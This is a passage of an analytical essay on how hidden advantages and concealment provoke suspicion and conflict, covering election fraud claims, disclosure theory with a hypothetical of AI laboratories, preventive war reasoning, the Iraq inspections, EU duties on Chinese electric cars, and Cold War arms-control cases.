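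Matching can only remove differences that the researcher has measured. Observers may have had local knowledge of coming trouble that the datasets don't record. Daxecker also classed each election only as seriously fraudulent or not. If the observed frauds were more brazen, citizens might have rebelled against them without any foreign report. Her study makes it likely that credible exposure can inflame a dispute, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

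In some of her matched comparisons, observed elections without serious fraud had less violence than similar unobserved ones. The evidence is weaker here, but the result makes sense because a trusted observer who finds nothing wrong gives losers a reason to believe the count. These findings may not carry over to inspectors who expose arms violations, since a government can respond to a violation without having to gather a crowd.

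### When people believe in fraud that did not happen

The losing side acts on what it believes about an election, and politicians can shape that belief. For *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues (2021) surveyed 4,283 Americans shortly after the 2018 midterm elections. One group saw four tweets in which prominent Republicans alleged fraud without evidence, another saw eight, and a third saw four followed by four fact-checks from news organizations. A comparison group saw tweets unrelated to politics.

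Four tweets lowered confidence in elections by 0.15 standard deviations, and eight lowered it by 0.17, which is not measurably more. Republicans, whose party had lost the House, reacted more strongly. Eight tweets lowered their confidence by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 39th. Fact-checks did not measurably help. Four tweets lowered Republicans' confidence by 0.18 standard deviations with or without fact-checks.

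Support for democracy itself did not fall. In a separate experiment, *Explicit voter fraud conspiracy cues increase belief* (Lyons and Workman, 2022) found that claims about rigged voting machines reduced confidence in elections, whichever party the claims targeted, but did not change satisfaction with democracy. Unrest is still possible, because people who storm a parliament over an election they think was stolen may believe they are defending democracy.

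Both experiments measured attitudes, so they do not show that a small drop in confidence leads to riots. Claims of fraud do not always reduce confidence, either. Berlinski and colleagues describe earlier surveys in which Trump's allegations before the 2016 election had no measurable effect on his own voters' confidence, which then rose when he won. The claims may matter most to people whose candidate has just lost and who want an explanation.

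After the November 2020 election, Trump repeatedly claimed for weeks that it had been stolen. His lawyers lost in court, and he pressed Georgia's top election official to "find" enough votes to reverse the result there. On January 6, 2021, after a rally against the election result, his supporters broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Joe Biden's victory. A later audit in Arizona's largest county found no fraud, but many of his supporters remained suspicious. Before the 2022 midterms, only 31% of Trump supporters agreed that American elections were fair, according to Good Authority's *Many Trump supporters now think US elections are fair*.

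The November 2026 midterms suggest that much depends on how the losing leader responds. Republicans lost both chambers of Congress, and Trump at first said he would accept the result. AP's *False claims of rigged elections are limited* reports that many defeated candidates conceded and no wave of lawsuits followed. Some researchers credited Trump's example, while others pointed to the scale of the defeat, which made it hard to claim that every state had cheated. Within days, however, Trump was asking whether anybody believed the election had been honest. Truthdig's *Election Denialism Is Losing Steam, But It's Not Dead Yet* describes how online talk of rigging then increased, though officials around the country had reported few voting problems.

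Claims of fraud can also be a pretext. Myanmar's army cited voter fraud when it seized power in February 2021, but the generals may not have believed the claim.

### What a court changed in Kenya

Kenya held a close presidential election in December 2007. Officials declared the incumbent, Mwai Kibaki, the winner amid complaints about the count, and he took the oath of office that evening. His opponent, Raila Odinga, refused to go to court because he believed Kibaki controlled the judges. Over the next two months, more than 1,100 people died and hundreds of thousands fled their homes. Police shot many of those who died, and local leaders organized some of the attacks, drawing on older disputes over land. The violence subsided after Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, brokered a deal that made Odinga prime minister. An official inquiry later concluded that the count was too defective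 to establish who had won.

Kenya's 2010 constitution created a Supreme Court with 14 days to rule on any challenge to a presidential election. Odinga lost again in 2013 and challenged the result there, but the court ruled against him. He said he disagreed with the judges but would respect their decision, and the country stayed mostly calm.

In 2017 Kenya's Supreme Court ruled in Raila Odinga's favor, annulling the August presidential election and ordering another. It did so partly because the electoral commission had disobeyed an order to open its computer servers, which the judges counted against it. But Odinga boycotted the second vote, saying the commission had not reformed. Dozens of people died in that year's unrest, many of them killed by police.

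Kenya's election commission was more open in 2022. It posted the result forms from polling stations online, so parties and newspapers could add up the votes themselves. Four of its seven members still disowned the outcome, calling the last stage of the count opaque. Odinga challenged the result in court. The judges ruled unanimously against him, and he accepted the ruling under protest. There was little violence, but he revived his complaints when he led street protests the following year.

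The court was one of several changes after 2008. Two communities that had fought each other in 2007 were on the same side in 2013 because their leaders had formed an alliance. Many Kenyans also dreaded a repeat of the bloodshed. Still, the court gave Odinga an alternative to calling people into the streets, and its 2017 ruling showed that a challenger could win there.

The United States also had courts in 2020, but they did not prevent the attack on the Capitol. A court can settle a dispute only if the losing side accepts the ruling or someone can enforce it. Police and troops cleared the Capitol, Congress certified the result that night, and Biden took office two weeks later.

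Rival states have no equivalent of a domestic court to settle their disputes. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between two countries only if both consent, and it has no police to enforce its judgments. A government that suspects a rival of cheating therefore has to judge the case itself, using whatever evidence the rival has not hidden. A party that loses an election can usually try again in a few years, whereas a state that falls behind a rival may believe it will get no second chance. A government also doesn't need a crowd before it can act. It may need allies, but they are easier to recruit when the rival has publicly broken an agreed rule.

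## What rivals infer from concealment

A government that must judge a rival's hidden conduct for itself can draw conclusions from the rival's silence, and may respond harshly even if it does not feel wronged. Economists worked out much of this reasoning by studying sellers who know more than their customers.

### Why silence looks like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling apples in closed boxes. Each box holds up to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may write a vague label or none at all, but cannot lie, because the buyer will count the apples later. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer will conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer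 will conclude that a box with no label is empty.

Buyers therefore assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller has told them. The seller foresees this, so its best choice is to reveal everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

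A company or state that fears a hostile reaction wants to look harmless, unlike a seller, who wants to look good. Suppose four laboratories each have a different level of capability, from one to four, with level four the most threatening. A rival doesn't know which laboratory is at which level, so it prepares against each according to the level it expects. Any laboratory can prove its level without expense or effort.

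If all four laboratories stay silent, the rival treats each as average, at level 2.5. The level-one laboratory has the most to gain from proving its level, so it discloses first. The average of the three still silent is now 3, which gives the level-two laboratory a stronger reason to disclose. Once it does, the average rises to 3.5. The level-three laboratory was better off silent when the rival took it for 2.5, but now it also gains by disclosing. Only the level-four laboratory is then still silent, so the rival can infer its level.

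Economists call this unraveling. The laboratories needn't take turns, because a rival that understands their incentives can work out the result immediately and draw an adverse inference about any laboratory that says nothing. This inference involves no resentment, and the level-four laboratory may have broken no rule.

What rivals infer from silence depends on what they think the silent party wants others to believe. A country hoping to deter an invasion would reveal a strong army, so its silence would suggest a weak one. Some countries want to look harmless to one enemy and dangerous to another, which makes their silence much harder to interpret.

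### When silence proves less

Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) give two conditions that the result requires when a company manager faces investors. Investors must know that the manager always has the information, and disclosure must cost nothing. Rivals often meet neither condition.

A laboratory that demonstrates its best model may help competitors work out how to build one, and an army that displays its missiles may show an enemy where to aim. Suppose that disclosure hurts each of the four laboratories as much as being thought 1.5 levels more capable. For the level-three laboratory, disclosing is then as bad as being taken for level 4.5. It stays silent, because even the most suspicious rival would only take it for level four. The rival can then no longer tell the level-three laboratory from the level-four one, and will overreact to the level-three laboratory if it keeps assuming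 the worst.

A developer may also not know what its model can do until it has tested the model thoroughly. A rival that believes the developer does know will wrongly conclude that it is hiding something.

Proving that something does not exist is harder still. Milgrom acknowledges that his model assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." A country can show inspectors a weapon, or an empty building, but it can't show them every place where a weapon might be. In the example, the process starts when the level-one laboratory proves that it is harmless. If it can't, the process never starts, and harmless and dangerous laboratories issue the same denials.

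Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts. If a salesman has ten test results and the buyer has time for three, the salesman reports the best three, and the buyer assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of these. Similarly, if a host country chooses which three of ten sites inspectors can visit, the inspectors should assume that the other seven are at least as worrying as the worst one they saw.

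Grossman suggested that sellers could offer a warranty against breakdown when nobody can easily check a product's quality. Buyers will then suspect any seller who offers less than full cover. A state could similarly promise to accept a penalty if a secret weapons program were discovered. But other countries would then have to enforce the penalty against a state that might already have the weapon.

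Observers may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which senders chose whether to disclose private information to receivers. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted these reactions accurately, and how much they withheld depended strongly on their predictions.

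In the example with costly disclosure, suppose that only the level-three and level-four laboratories stay silent, so their average level is 3.5. A trusting rival who thinks silence means nothing will estimate their average at 2.5 and prepare for opponents a full level weaker than they are. Customers in a shop might correct this kind of mistake once they find out what they bought, but an intelligence agency may wait years to learn what a rival was hiding, if it ever does.

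People's wishes can also affect how they interpret silence. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet varied whether the hidden information reflected on the person trying to guess it. Participants were less skeptical when skepticism would have led to an unflattering conclusion about themselves. A company proud of its lead may therefore be slow to conclude that a quiet competitor has overtaken it.

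### When suspicion is enough to act

A rival that cannot settle the question still has to decide what to do. Let p be the probability that the hidden program exists, L the loss it would cause, and C the cost of acting against it. If acting is sure to remove the threat, a rival that cares only about expected losses will act when:

p × L > C

Suppose a rival would lose 100 from a suspected program and 30 from acting to stop it. The rival then acts whenever it puts the probability that the program exists above 30%, even though there may well be no program. If the action would succeed only half the time, that probability has to be above 60%.

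How a competitor gained its advantage does not affect the calculation, except that a broken promise may raise p. This is the simplest form of the fear explanation, and it can lead to war between governments that hold no grudge against each other.

Poor intelligence makes both kinds of mistake more common. Suppose a government suspects 100 rivals over many years, and 20 of them have a hidden program. Its intelligence service is right either 95% or 75% of the time, whether or not a rival has a program. The table shows the results if the government follows the formula and the cost of acting is always 30.

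| Accuracy of intelligence | Loss of 100 from a program | Loss of 1,000 from a program |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 program missed, 4 mistaken attacks | 1 program missed, 4 mistaken attacks |
| 75% | 5 programs missed, 20 mistaken attacks | No programs missed, 80 mistaken attacks |

With 75% accuracy, the service reports a program in 35 cases, of which 15 are real. Each reported program therefore has about a 43% chance of being real, which is enough to justify an attack when the loss is 100. Five of the other 65 rivals also have a program, a chance of about 8% for each, so the government does not attack them.

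A loss of 1,000 lowers the threshold for attacking from 30% to 3%. The government then attacks even the rivals that its intelligence service has cleared, because the remaining 8% chance of disaster is above the threshold. Better intelligence would lower that chance to about 1%, which is below the threshold, and spare 76 innocent countries.

More uncertainty does not always increase both missed programs and mistaken attacks. A government with no intelligence would assign every rival a 20% chance of having a program. With a loss of 100, it would attack nobody, so it would miss all 20 programs but make no mistaken attacks.

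The government also needs to know how good its information is. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that justified certainty about an opponent's military promotes peace, but that leaders and their advisers often overstate how precise their information is, which can make war more likely. He expects this error most often when the officials responsible for diplomacy are shut out of the assessment, or when leaders have no combat experience. In the example, a leader who treats an 8% chance as 40% would attack a country that, by the formula, they should leave alone.

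Governments can respond to a rival with limited containment, meaning restrictions short of war. *Hedging for Better Bets*, which models a declining state facing a rising one, finds that containment reduces a hostile rising state's incentive to feign cooperation. The declining state then has better reason to believe that a cooperative rival is sincere, and no longer needs to attack as a precaution. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state already knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible.

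### Why rivals fail to find a bargain

War destroys things both sides could have kept, so even frightened governments should prefer a deal. Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 whoever won. A can expect 50 from fighting and B 30, so any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as war would.

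*Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. An explanation of war between rational governments therefore has to show why they couldn't find a settlement or trust it. Fearon concluded that there are essentially two reasons.

One reason states fight is that they have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A has secretly developed a weapon that raises its chance of winning from 60% to 85%, so it expects 75 from war and won't accept less. B still believes the old odds and won't give up more than 70, so they fight. If B knew about the weapon, it would concede up to 95. But A would claim to have such a weapon even if it didn't, so B has little reason to believe it, and a demonstration might teach B how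 to defend itself.

The other is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. If everyone can see that A will be much stronger in five years, A can promise not to demand more territory then, but B has no way to enforce the promise, so it may decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Concealment plays no part here, so openness alone would not prevent every war that starts from fear. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligent AI, and considers this commitment problem the greater of the two dangers.

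Debs and Monteiro narrow the second explanation. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which governments choose to make, rather than from economic growth. The danger therefore comes mainly from hidden investments, since a rival can deter those it can see. The rival may also have little time to find a hidden program, because attacking could become much more dangerous once the program produces weapons.

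In the model, war becomes more likely as its cost to the attacker (C) falls and as the attacker becomes less certain about the program. If C falls from 30 to 10, the threshold falls from 30% to 10%, so the government acts on weaker evidence. A very strong country may therefore be more likely than a weak one to attack a rival that has nothing to hide.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs under international inspection. Iraq secretly destroyed much of its stock that summer and didn't keep good enough records to prove it. Until 1995, it denied having made biological weapons. Inspectors left the country in 1998, and when they returned in November 2002, Iraq had to account for those four years as well.

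The Security Council demanded a complete declaration and warned that omissions combined with a failure to cooperate would be a further breach. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages in December, but they left many old questions unanswered. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, said that Iraq had not accounted for about 1,000 tons of chemical agent or provided convincing evidence that it had destroyed its anthrax. He cautioned that missing records did not prove that the weapons existed.

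The US government treated the gaps as signs of hidden stockpiles and invaded Iraq in March 2003. American investigators searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had no such stockpiles and had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

Iraq could not prove that it no longer had the weapons, and its president, Saddam Hussein, had a reason not to try too hard. The investigators concluded that he wanted the United Nations to believe he had disarmed, so that it would lift its economic sanctions, but also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. A full and convincing disclosure would have exposed his weakness to Iran, which he had fought for eight years. American officials were right that he was being evasive, but they wrongly inferred that he was hiding weapons.

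The inspections could have helped correct the mistake. UN inspectors carried out more than 700 before the war and found no stockpiles. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official initially thought it 70% likely that Iraq had stockpiles, and that the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding them if they existed. Finding nothing should then reduce the probability to about 54%, or to about 19% if a longer search had a 90% chance of success. An official who thought Iraq could hide anything from inspectors would have kept the estimate at 70%, but a search that finds nothing cannot be a reason to raise it.

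Scholars disagree about whether this was a reasonable mistake. Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States could not rule out that Iraq was arming, and that a preventive war can be rational under such uncertainty. They reject the widespread view that misperception and other irrational behavior caused the war. The political scientist David Lake had put more weight on errors of judgment in both governments, and the three debated the question in a series of blog posts in 2013.

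Some evidence supports Lake's side. In October 2002, the State Department's intelligence bureau objected that the evidence did not show Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program. The administration expressed much less doubt in public. That resembles the overconfidence Schub describes, though it could also mean that officials had decided on war and were choosing evidence to support it.

Stieb (2023), a historian who reviewed two decades of writing on the Iraq War, sorts scholars into two groups by how they explain the invasion. Some, including Debs and Monteiro, hold that the Bush administration acted mainly out of fear of Iraqi weapons after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Others see those weapons largely as a justification for extending American dominance. If the second group is right, the war is weak evidence about adverse inference, although the argument from Iraq's silence still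 helped persuade the public.

Fear was not the only motive the administration offered. In September 2002, President George W. Bush also told the United Nations that Iraq had broken rules by defying UN resolutions for a decade. The case therefore shows how wrong an inference from concealment can be, but not how the United States would have reacted to the same suspicion about a country that had broken no rules.

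### A trade rule that penalizes silence

Governments have also written adverse inference into law. If a foreign government subsidizes its exporters, an importing country may charge an extra duty to offset the subsidy. To calculate the duty, investigators need the exporters' accounts, but they cannot force a company abroad to hand them over. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules therefore allow investigators to rely on the "facts available" when a company or government withholds necessary information. Under EU law, the result may be less favorable to exporters than if they had cooperated. American law goes further and expressly permits investigators to draw an inference adverse to a party that has not cooperated to the best of its ability.

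The European Commission used this procedure against electric cars made in China. In October 2024, it imposed duties for five years, on top of the ordinary 10% import duty:

| Producer | Additional duty |
|---|---|
| BYD | 17.0% |
| Geely | 18.8% |
| SAIC | 35.3% |
| Tesla, which asked for its own calculation | 7.8% |
| Other companies that cooperated | 20.7% |
| All companies that did not cooperate | 35.3% |

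The Commission examined BYD, Geely and SAIC as a sample. Other companies that cooperated paid a rate based on the sample's average, while those that did not paid the highest rate in the sample. On a car with a customs value of €30,000, the additional duty was €6,210 for a cooperating company outside the sample and €10,590 for one that did not cooperate.

The difference of €4,380 is only a rough measure of what silence cost, because the Commission had also used facts available for parts of SAIC's own calculation where it considered the information incomplete. SAIC objected that investigators had asked for commercially sensitive details, including its batteries' chemical formulas. If so, SAIC may have been reluctant because revealing secrets would harm its business, as with the level-three laboratory, and its reluctance would be weak evidence of large subsidies.

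Still, the conditions for an adverse inference are much better in a subsidy investigation than they were in Iraq. Companies are known to keep accounts, and investigators can check them on site but must by law protect confidential information. A company with small subsidies can therefore usually prove that they are small, as Tesla did, and it gives up less by doing so than a state would by opening its military sites. The rule is less fair when the missing information belongs to the company's suppliers or to the Chinese government, because the company is then penalized for what someone else withheld.

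Heavier penalties for silence can reduce disclosure. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) analyzed a seller who must compensate buyers if they discover that he withheld an estimate of an asset's value. As the damages or the chance of getting caught increases, the seller discloses less often. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset they know little about, which makes silence more profitable. An import duty shouldn't have this effect, because the money goes to the public budget rather than to customers, so they have no reason to pay more for a silent company's cars.

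WTO judges have ruled that investigators may use "facts available" to fill gaps in the evidence, but not simply to punish a company. China challenged the EU duties at the WTO, and companies can contest them in EU courts. The Commission can also review the duties before the five years are over, or accept an exporter's promise to charge a minimum price in place of the duties. A company that has overpaid may get a refund.

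## How states have responded to hidden military gains

Trade officials can impose a higher duty when information is withheld, but a government that discovers a rival's hidden missiles has no set penalty to apply. Its response depends on what its leaders fear and resent, and on what voters will tolerate. Political scientists have run experiments on voters, while the evidence about leaders comes mostly from history.

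### What voters consider a fair settlement

In *Fair is Fair*, Kertzer and Rathbun (2015) combined a laboratory bargaining game with archival research on British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars. They used nine choices about sharing points with a stranger to separate "prosocial" players, who mostly preferred equal shares, from "proself" players, who wanted more for themselves or a bigger lead over the other person. When bargaining power in the game passed to the proposer after the first round, proself players cut their offers by an average of 4.1 points and prosocial players by 3.6, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

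In an experimental game, prosocial players stopped being more generous than other players when their partners were consistently selfish. Fair-minded leaders may therefore treat a habitual cheat much as other leaders would. But the shift in power was visible to everyone and was produced by the game's rules, so the experiment does not show how players react to a hidden gain.

*A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2016) reports a 2012 survey of 2,500 American adults. Each read about a dispute between the United States and Russia over a resource-rich part of the Arctic to which neither had a clear claim. The researchers randomly varied the Russian leader's tone and the outcome, which was either one of eleven peaceful divisions of the territory or a war that killed about 1,500 troops on each side. Respondents then said whether they approved of how the president had handled the dispute.

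The president's approval was 29% when the United States peacefully gave up the whole territory, 80% when it got half, and 66% when it got all of it. Raising the American share from 40% to 50% increased approval by 29 points. Voters wanted a fair half, and taking more than that did not raise the president's approval.

In one version the Russian leader called for negotiations, and in the other he threatened to settle the matter on the battlefield. The threat lowered approval of settlements that gave the United States less than half, from about 38% to 32%. It also raised approval of a victorious war from 28% to 46%, while approval after a defeat was about 18%. A president who cares only about approval, and who expects to win with probability p, can therefore expect this percentage from fighting after a threat:

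18 + 28p

With a 40% chance of victory, the president's expected approval from fighting is about 29%, roughly the same as for peacefully accepting a fifth of the territory. If the odds are any better, fighting is more popular. After a moderate statement, however, even a victory was less popular than any settlement.

The same territorial loss can thus be much harder for a leader to accept if the rival behaves badly to get the territory. Resentment is one explanation, but voters also learn from a threat that the rival is dangerous, so fear could have contributed. The experiment didn't test secrecy, but Gottfried and Trager expect it to matter because people who cannot see how leaders reached a deal judge its fairness by the result, which makes a small share look worse.

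### What a broken promise adds

In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) kept a military buildup the same and varied whether it broke a promise. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan would announce a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the buildup broke an earlier commitment, either China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint.

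That information reduced the share of respondents likely to believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the drop was only 5 points and could have been due to chance. Takei also asked about each country whether respondents supported the new policy, would work with the government, and trusted the government and its citizens. Only three of these eight comparisons showed a significant drop, and willingness to work with the government did not drop significantly for either country.

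The broken promise therefore changed what respondents expected from the country more than how they wanted to deal with it. They seem to have treated it mainly as evidence of how the country would behave later, which fits fear better than grievance. However, the promises were vague, both buildups were public, and the respondents were watching a dispute between two other countries. A government that had disarmed because it trusted such a promise would have more reason to be angry.

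People may not clearly separate moral condemnation of a rival from fear of it. In an experiment in *Just business?*, Americans read about a fictional state that was developing nuclear weapons. Its offensive capability, past conduct and conflicting interests led them to condemn it morally, and this condemnation helped explain why they saw it as a threat. A poll that finds voters outraged by a rival's secret weapon may therefore also be measuring their fear.

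A state that hides an act can also deny it. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) told about 2,800 Americans that an unnamed country might have invaded its neighbor or imprisoned its political opponents. Compared with a refusal to comment, a denial made respondents less certain of the country's guilt and reduced their support for punishment by a fifth of a standard deviation. Admitting the act but citing special circumstances, such as a terrorist threat, reduced support by nearly twice as much. A rebuttal from the United Nations canceled the effect of the denial but only part of the effect of the excuse. Foreign-policy officials from several countries reacted similarly.

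If this holds for weapons, a hidden violation may provoke less punishment than an open one until somebody can prove it. None of these experiments compared a secret gain with an equal open one, though, and for that comparison there are only historical cases:

| Case | Did it break an accepted rule? | Did the state hide it? | How large was the gain? | How did the other side respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
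| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | No treaty, but the Soviet Union gave false assurances | Yes | American officials disagreed | Naval blockade and preparations for an attack, then a trade |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, discovered in 1983 | Yes | It disguised the purpose | Small, as the radar never entered service | Six years of protest, but no rupture |
| Russia's 9M729 missile, subject of a public accusation in 2014 | Yes, according to NATO | Yes | Moderate | Sanctions on two companies, then withdrawal from the treaty |
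| AUKUS submarine agreement, 2021 | No arms limit | Yes, from France | France lost a very large order but no security | Recall of ambassadors and a delay in trade talks |
| Sputnik, 1957 | No | It announced the satellite but hid its missile program | Looked large at the time | Heavy spending on missiles, space and education |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | No | The ratios were public | Japan got 60% of the American battleship tonnage | Lasting resentment, and withdrawal after more than a decade |

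### Cuba in 1962

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. Soviet officials assured the Americans that they were sending only defensive weapons. In September, President John F. Kennedy publicly warned of the gravest consequences if offensive missiles appeared on the island. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on October 14.

No treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union prohibited the Soviet deployment of nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States had announced that it would station its own Jupiter missiles in Turkey, within range of the Soviet Union, and fifteen were there by 1962. The Soviet Union protested but did not threaten to remove them by force. The two deployments are a rare close match, since both put nuclear missiles near a rival, but only the Soviet one was secret.

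Kennedy recorded many of the meetings with his advisers. On the first evening, October 16, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reported that the military chiefs believed the missiles would substantially change the strategic balance. McNamara thought they would not change it at all, and called the matter a domestic political problem. Kennedy compared the deployment to the United States suddenly putting such missiles in Turkey, which he thought would be dangerous. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, reminded him that the United States had put missiles there.

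Kennedy worried more that evening about his own warning. He said that a month earlier he should have told the public that the United States didn't care about missiles in Cuba. Because he had instead said that it would not accept them, he thought that doing nothing would encourage the Soviet Union to take greater risks elsewhere. The false assurances had contributed to this problem by making the warning seem safe to give. If the Soviet Union had announced the deployment in July, Kennedy would not yet have ruled it out.

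The secrecy also left Kennedy only days to act before crews could fire the missiles, but it helped him win support. On October 22, before he announced the blockade on television, he asked his advisers to stress that the Soviet Union had acted in secret and lied about it, whereas American bases abroad rested on published agreements. The Organization of American States backed the blockade the next day. Some of Kennedy's advisers later said that an open deployment would have been much harder to oppose. Cuba's leaders had asked the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, to make their defense agreement public, but he refused.

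The lies made Kennedy angry. On October 18, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told him in person that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive. Robert Lovett, a former defense secretary who saw Kennedy just afterward, recalled him saying he had never heard so many barefaced lies in so short a time.

Kennedy nevertheless made a deal. On October 27, he told his advisers that exchanging the Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet missiles in Cuba would look like a fair trade to any rational person. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove the Jupiters. Gottfried and Trager note that the Americans threatened to call off the Jupiter trade if the Soviets made it public. But the administration was prepared to accept a public trade if the UN secretary-general proposed it. Kennedy was willing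 to lose the missiles but did not want to be seen giving them up under a Soviet threat. He also hid the bargain from Turkey.

The Soviet deception over missiles in Cuba probably had less effect on whether the United States objected than on how quickly it acted and how much support it received. Kennedy's September warning applied to offensive missiles whether they arrived openly or secretly, and he had to answer to voters and critics in Congress. If anger at the lie had governed his decisions, he would have found it harder to make the Soviet Union a concession.

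### Two violations of arms treaties

The Soviet Union broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 when it built a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty limited defenses against incoming missiles. Because large radars can guide such defenses as well as warn of an attack, it allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's edges, facing outward. In 1983, American satellites photographed the huge radar under construction hundreds of miles inside the Soviet border, facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft.

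The United States declared the radar a violation and demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle it. But it stayed in the treaty, and in December 1987, with the dispute unresolved, it signed another, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. By then the Soviet Union had stopped construction and let members of Congress visit the site. It agreed to dismantle the radar in September 1989, and the following month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar was a violation. In 1991 the two countries signed a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons.

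Admitting a violation should ease a rival's grievance, and dismantling the radar should ease its fear. The Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar within weeks, so the final settlement cannot show which mattered more. But the United States had already shown restraint for six years while the Soviet government denied the violation, so an admission cannot explain that restraint. A better explanation is that the United States lost little by waiting, because the radar was unfinished and impossible to move, and satellites could follow every stage of its construction.

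The INF Treaty ended over a violation that was harder to monitor. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, and their right to inspect each other's sites expired in 2001. According to American intelligence, Russia later disguised the purpose of its tests of a new cruise missile, the 9M729. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the missile more than 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

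The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied it, later saying the missile could fly only 480 kilometers, and accused the United States of violations of its own. In December 2017, the US government restricted exports to two Russian companies involved. The following October, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, and it left in August 2019. Less than three weeks later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

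This slow escalation is consistent with Morse and Pratt's finding on denials. American officials kept much of their evidence secret to protect their sources, and NATO members did not jointly declare Russia in violation until December 2018. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's launcher and canister to foreign officials. The United States did not attend, saying that a static display could not establish the missile's range.

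Russia had by then deployed several battalions of the missiles, which could threaten Europe but not most of the United States. The Russian violation gave the United States a justification for leaving the treaty, but concern about China may have made it more willing to do so. China had never joined the treaty and had lawfully built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations could explain both why the Soviet Union confessed and why the Krasnoyarsk dispute ended better than the INF dispute. He was trying to end the Cold War when his government dismantled the radar, whereas Russia had seized Crimea and was fighting in eastern Ukraine when the INF dispute reached a crisis.

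### When an ally does the deceiving

In September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security partnership that would provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. At the same time, Australia canceled an approximately A$90 billion program to build twelve conventional submarines designed by the French company Naval Group. The three governments had negotiated for months without telling France.

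The French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, called the decision a stab in the back and accused the partners of lying. France recalled its ambassadors to Australia and, for the first time, the United States. The European Union postponed a round of trade talks with Australia.

France had no reason to fear Australian submarines, which makes AUKUS the clearest case of resentment among the six. The quarrel also eased as the grievance explanation predicts, even though the submarine plan did not change. A week after the announcement, President Joe Biden acknowledged in a joint statement with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that open consultation among allies would have helped. The French ambassador soon returned to Washington. Relations with Australia took longer to recover, and improved after a new Australian government agreed in June 2022 to pay Naval Group €555 million.

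France had also lost a lot of business, and might have reacted angrily even if Australia had canceled openly. In 2016, Poland broke off talks about buying French-made helicopters for about €3 billion. President François Hollande postponed a visit to Warsaw, but France did not recall its ambassador. This milder reaction is consistent with the deception having added to France's anger at Australia, but the Australian program was also many times larger. Macron also had domestic reasons to show his anger, as he faced an election in April 2022.

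France stopped well short of a lasting break, and it needed the United States for its own security. The public might support harsher treatment of an ally with less leverage. *The Politics of Alliance Cohesion* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,502 Americans, found strong support for coercive measures against uncooperative allies, including economic sanctions and cuts in military aid. However, uncooperative behavior includes more than deception, and endorsing sanctions in a survey has no consequences for respondents.

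### Sputnik and the Washington Naval Treaty

The Soviet Union broke no rule when it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Both it and the United States had said in 1955 that they intended to launch one. Yet within a year the US government had created the space agency NASA and a new military research agency, and had begun spending heavily on science education. It also sped up its missile programs. In December 1957, NATO agreed to accept American intermediate-range missiles in Europe, which led to the deployment of Jupiter missiles in Turkey.

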